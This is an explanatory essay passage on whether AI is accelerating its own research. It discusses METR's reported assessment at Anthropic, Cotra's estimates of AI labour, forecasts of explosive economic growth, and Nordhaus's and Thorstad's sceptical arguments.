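Less than six weeks after Naam published his essay, METR reported the first strong evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development. It had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

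*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

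AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was doing little research at the time, so a faster pace alone doesn't prove that a feedback loop is working. The case that Anthropic has such a loop relies heavily on nonpublic evidence that METR saw.

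Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, tried to work out how much AI labour the result implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in steps:

1. Growth in training compute supplies part of the progress and has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must have become about 2 to 3 times faster for the total to double.
2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
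3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so the figure today may be about 10 times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of 12 times, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. If Cotra is roughly right, doubling the pace takes a very large amount of extra labour. But she warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

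METR's finding is compatible with Naam's estimate. While AI is taking over a growing share of research, research input rises quickly, so progress can accelerate even if r is low. The acceleration would fade once AI had taken over nearly all the work. However, the finding does weaken one of Naam's supporting arguments, that there was no sign of acceleration yet.

It also complicates comparisons with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of runaway AI research during 2027. Naam notes that the scenario had AI completing 11-hour tasks 80% of the time by July 2026, 44 times OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz considers the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam says the group's members still describe the scenario as roughly the future they expect. Both comparisons can be correct, because long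 before AI can work alone, it can greatly speed up people who keep correcting it.

### Why one fast sector need not speed up the economy

Even a successful software loop would speed up only AI at first. Some people in the industry expect the rest of the economy to follow quickly. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a summary of an essay by economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, lists several such forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which the summary gives as growth of 100% a year. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% in advanced economies is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5% more reasonable.

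| Growth a year | Time for output to double | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the recent American rate) | 35 years | 1.3 times |
| 4 to 5% (Moll and Imas) | 14 to 18 years | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| 10 to 15% (Amodei) | 5 to 7 years | 4 to 8 times |
| 30% (Aschenbrenner) | 2.6 years | 51 times |
| 100% (Douglas) | 1 year | 32,768 times |

Moll and Imas are sceptical only by the standards of the AI industry, because growth of 4 to 5% would be at least twice the recent American rate.

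A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its productivity growth. In *Singularity review repost*, the economist John Quiggin (2012) uses this to criticise Kurzweil's forecasts. He argues that the effect of cheap computing depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is below 1, people buy more computing as it gets cheaper but spend less on it in total, so its share of the economy shrinks.

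Suppose computing starts at 2% of spending, its productivity grows by 35% a year, as under Moore's law, and its price halves every two years, while spending on everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, each halving of the price raises the amount of computing people buy by 41%, but spending on computing falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, each halving raises the amount 2.8-fold, and spending rises by 41%.

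| Year | Share of spending, elasticity 0.5 | Points added to growth | Share of spending, elasticity 1.5 | Points added to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.7 | 2% | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.5% | 0.2 | 7.5% | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 25% | 8.6 |

Computers improve at the same rate in both cases, but in the first they become almost free and hardly matter to growth, while in the second they drive an economic boom. Growth would stay steady only if the elasticity were very close to 1.

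Quiggin thought the true figure was slightly above 1 when he first published his review in the mid-2000s. The economist J. W. Mason disagreed in a comment under the repost. He reported that the value of all computers in the United States rose by only 3% between 2001 and 2011, although official statistics recorded a 133% rise in their quantity, and concluded that computing was heading towards the first case. Spending on AI data centres has almost certainly reversed that trend. But companies are doing much of this spending in anticipation of demand, so it doesn't yet show how much AI people will want to buy when it is cheap.

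#### Tasks that AI can't do

AI could also raise growth by doing other sectors' work, but the tasks it can't do would then limit output. Suppose every product needs a fixed amount of time on each of many tasks, and AI takes over 30% of that time for free. The workers it replaces move to the other 70%, and output rises by 1/0.7, or 43%. If this takes ten years, it adds about 3.6 percentage points a year to growth. If it takes two, it adds nearly 20 points a year, but only for those two years.

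*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2025) compares a one-off productivity gain to the light bulb, which made people permanently more productive but stopped adding to growth once everyone had it. The paper contrasts this with two kinds of invention that raise growth for longer: those like the dynamo, which led to further inventions in many industries, and those like the microscope, which helped scientists make discoveries. An AI that could do research in general would be like the microscope.

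Noahpinion adds that an industry usually adopts a technology once it is good enough to pay for itself, gains quickly, and then stops gaining. Steady progress in AI could therefore produce short booms in different industries at different times, with a much smaller effect on the economy as a whole.

### The case for very fast growth

The strongest argument for double-digit growth is that AI could remove the main limit on growth in rich countries, the supply of workers. As in Hanson's theory, if chips could do the work, the labour force would grow as fast as chip production.

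80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run, does the work of a skilled office worker, and might bring in $20 an hour or more. An hour's revenue would pay for ten chips for an hour. Investors would put trillions of dollars into making more, and the new chips would help design and build the next ones. This loop needs no breakthroughs in software, so it could work even if r for AI research turned out to be low. Wages for office work would fall as chips multiplied, and chip factories take years to build, so the tenfold return would not last long, but it could fall a great deal and still be far higher than the return on most investments.

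The gains may also come well before full automation. In the economic model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and exceeds 30% a year when it has automated 50 to 70%. Epoch's researchers were surprised that the effect came so early and that it persisted when they changed the model's assumptions. *The AI explosion might never happen* gives Davidson's median estimate of the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate them all as 2.9 years, with an 80% confidence interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

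History offers some support beyond the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, one participant, Tamay, points out that many countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Those countries were mostly adopting existing technology, but they show that people can build roads, houses and factories that quickly.

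Amodei's prediction comes closest to the stream of major advances implied by singularity forecasts. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He allowed for slow experiments and clinical trials, but argued that sufficiently intelligent AI would find ways to speed them up and need fewer of them. This could happen even if Moll and Imas are right about growth, since a cheap cure for Alzheimer's disease might add little to GDP.

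Whether AI could restart acceleration depends mainly on how far it can replace workers in practice. If the tasks left to people are hard to automate and essential to everything else, growth stays close to the rate Moll and Imas expect. This limit on growth disappears if robots can do most physical work soon after AI can do office work well. Evidence from chatbots and programming can't settle the question, because neither involves much physical work.

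### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus devised tests that could reveal an approaching singularity. In his model, growth explodes only if computers and software can easily replace ordinary labour and capital. Before such an explosion, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, capital should receive a rising share of national income, and information technology should make up a rising share of the capital stock.

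The economy failed five of his seven tests. It passed the tests on capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock, but he calculated that these trends would take around a century to produce a singularity.

More recent data would probably change the results only slightly. The AI boom must have raised information technology's share of the capital stock, but the modest pickup in American productivity since 2022 is still too short to count as a sustained acceleration.

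The tests work well against steady acceleration, which should have left traces in decades of data. They are much weaker against the theory that acceleration begins only once AI passes some threshold of ability, because Nordhaus measured how well past computers replaced workers. A spreadsheet can't replace a laboratory technician, but if a future AI can, the old measurements won't apply to it.

### Thorstad's objections

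Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered. He notes that even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most defenders expect faster growth. He thinks growth that fast, sustained over several orders of magnitude, is so unusual that people should give it a low probability without strong evidence.

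Defenders can reply that the growth rate of the world economy has already jumped twice, and that METR has since measured an acceleration inside an AI company. This makes a further acceleration less extraordinary. But a doubling of the pace at one company is still far from a machine that surpasses people by as much as people surpass mice, a comparison Thorstad takes from the philosopher David Chalmers.

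He also relies on the growing difficulty of finding ideas. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The general reply is that falling yields don't prevent an explosion if r is above 1, as chips show. This reply is weak for drugs, because much of the cost comes from testing them on patients, whom AI researchers can't supply.

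Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. If it did, fifty years of Moore's law would have made computers 33 million times more intelligent, and he asks what that could mean. Quiggin gives the example of weather forecasting, where steady improvement has required exponential growth in computing. Defenders can avoid this difficulty by measuring how much research AI does instead of how intelligent it is, but they must then show that more research of the kind AI can do leads to better AI, a link that Naam and Forethought dispute.

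These objections apply most strongly to an explosion that ends in superintelligence, and Thorstad says weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. A faster stream of major advances would require much less than such an explosion. In the example with an r of 0.5, the loop fades, but after seven years the same chips can still do eight times as much research as at the start.
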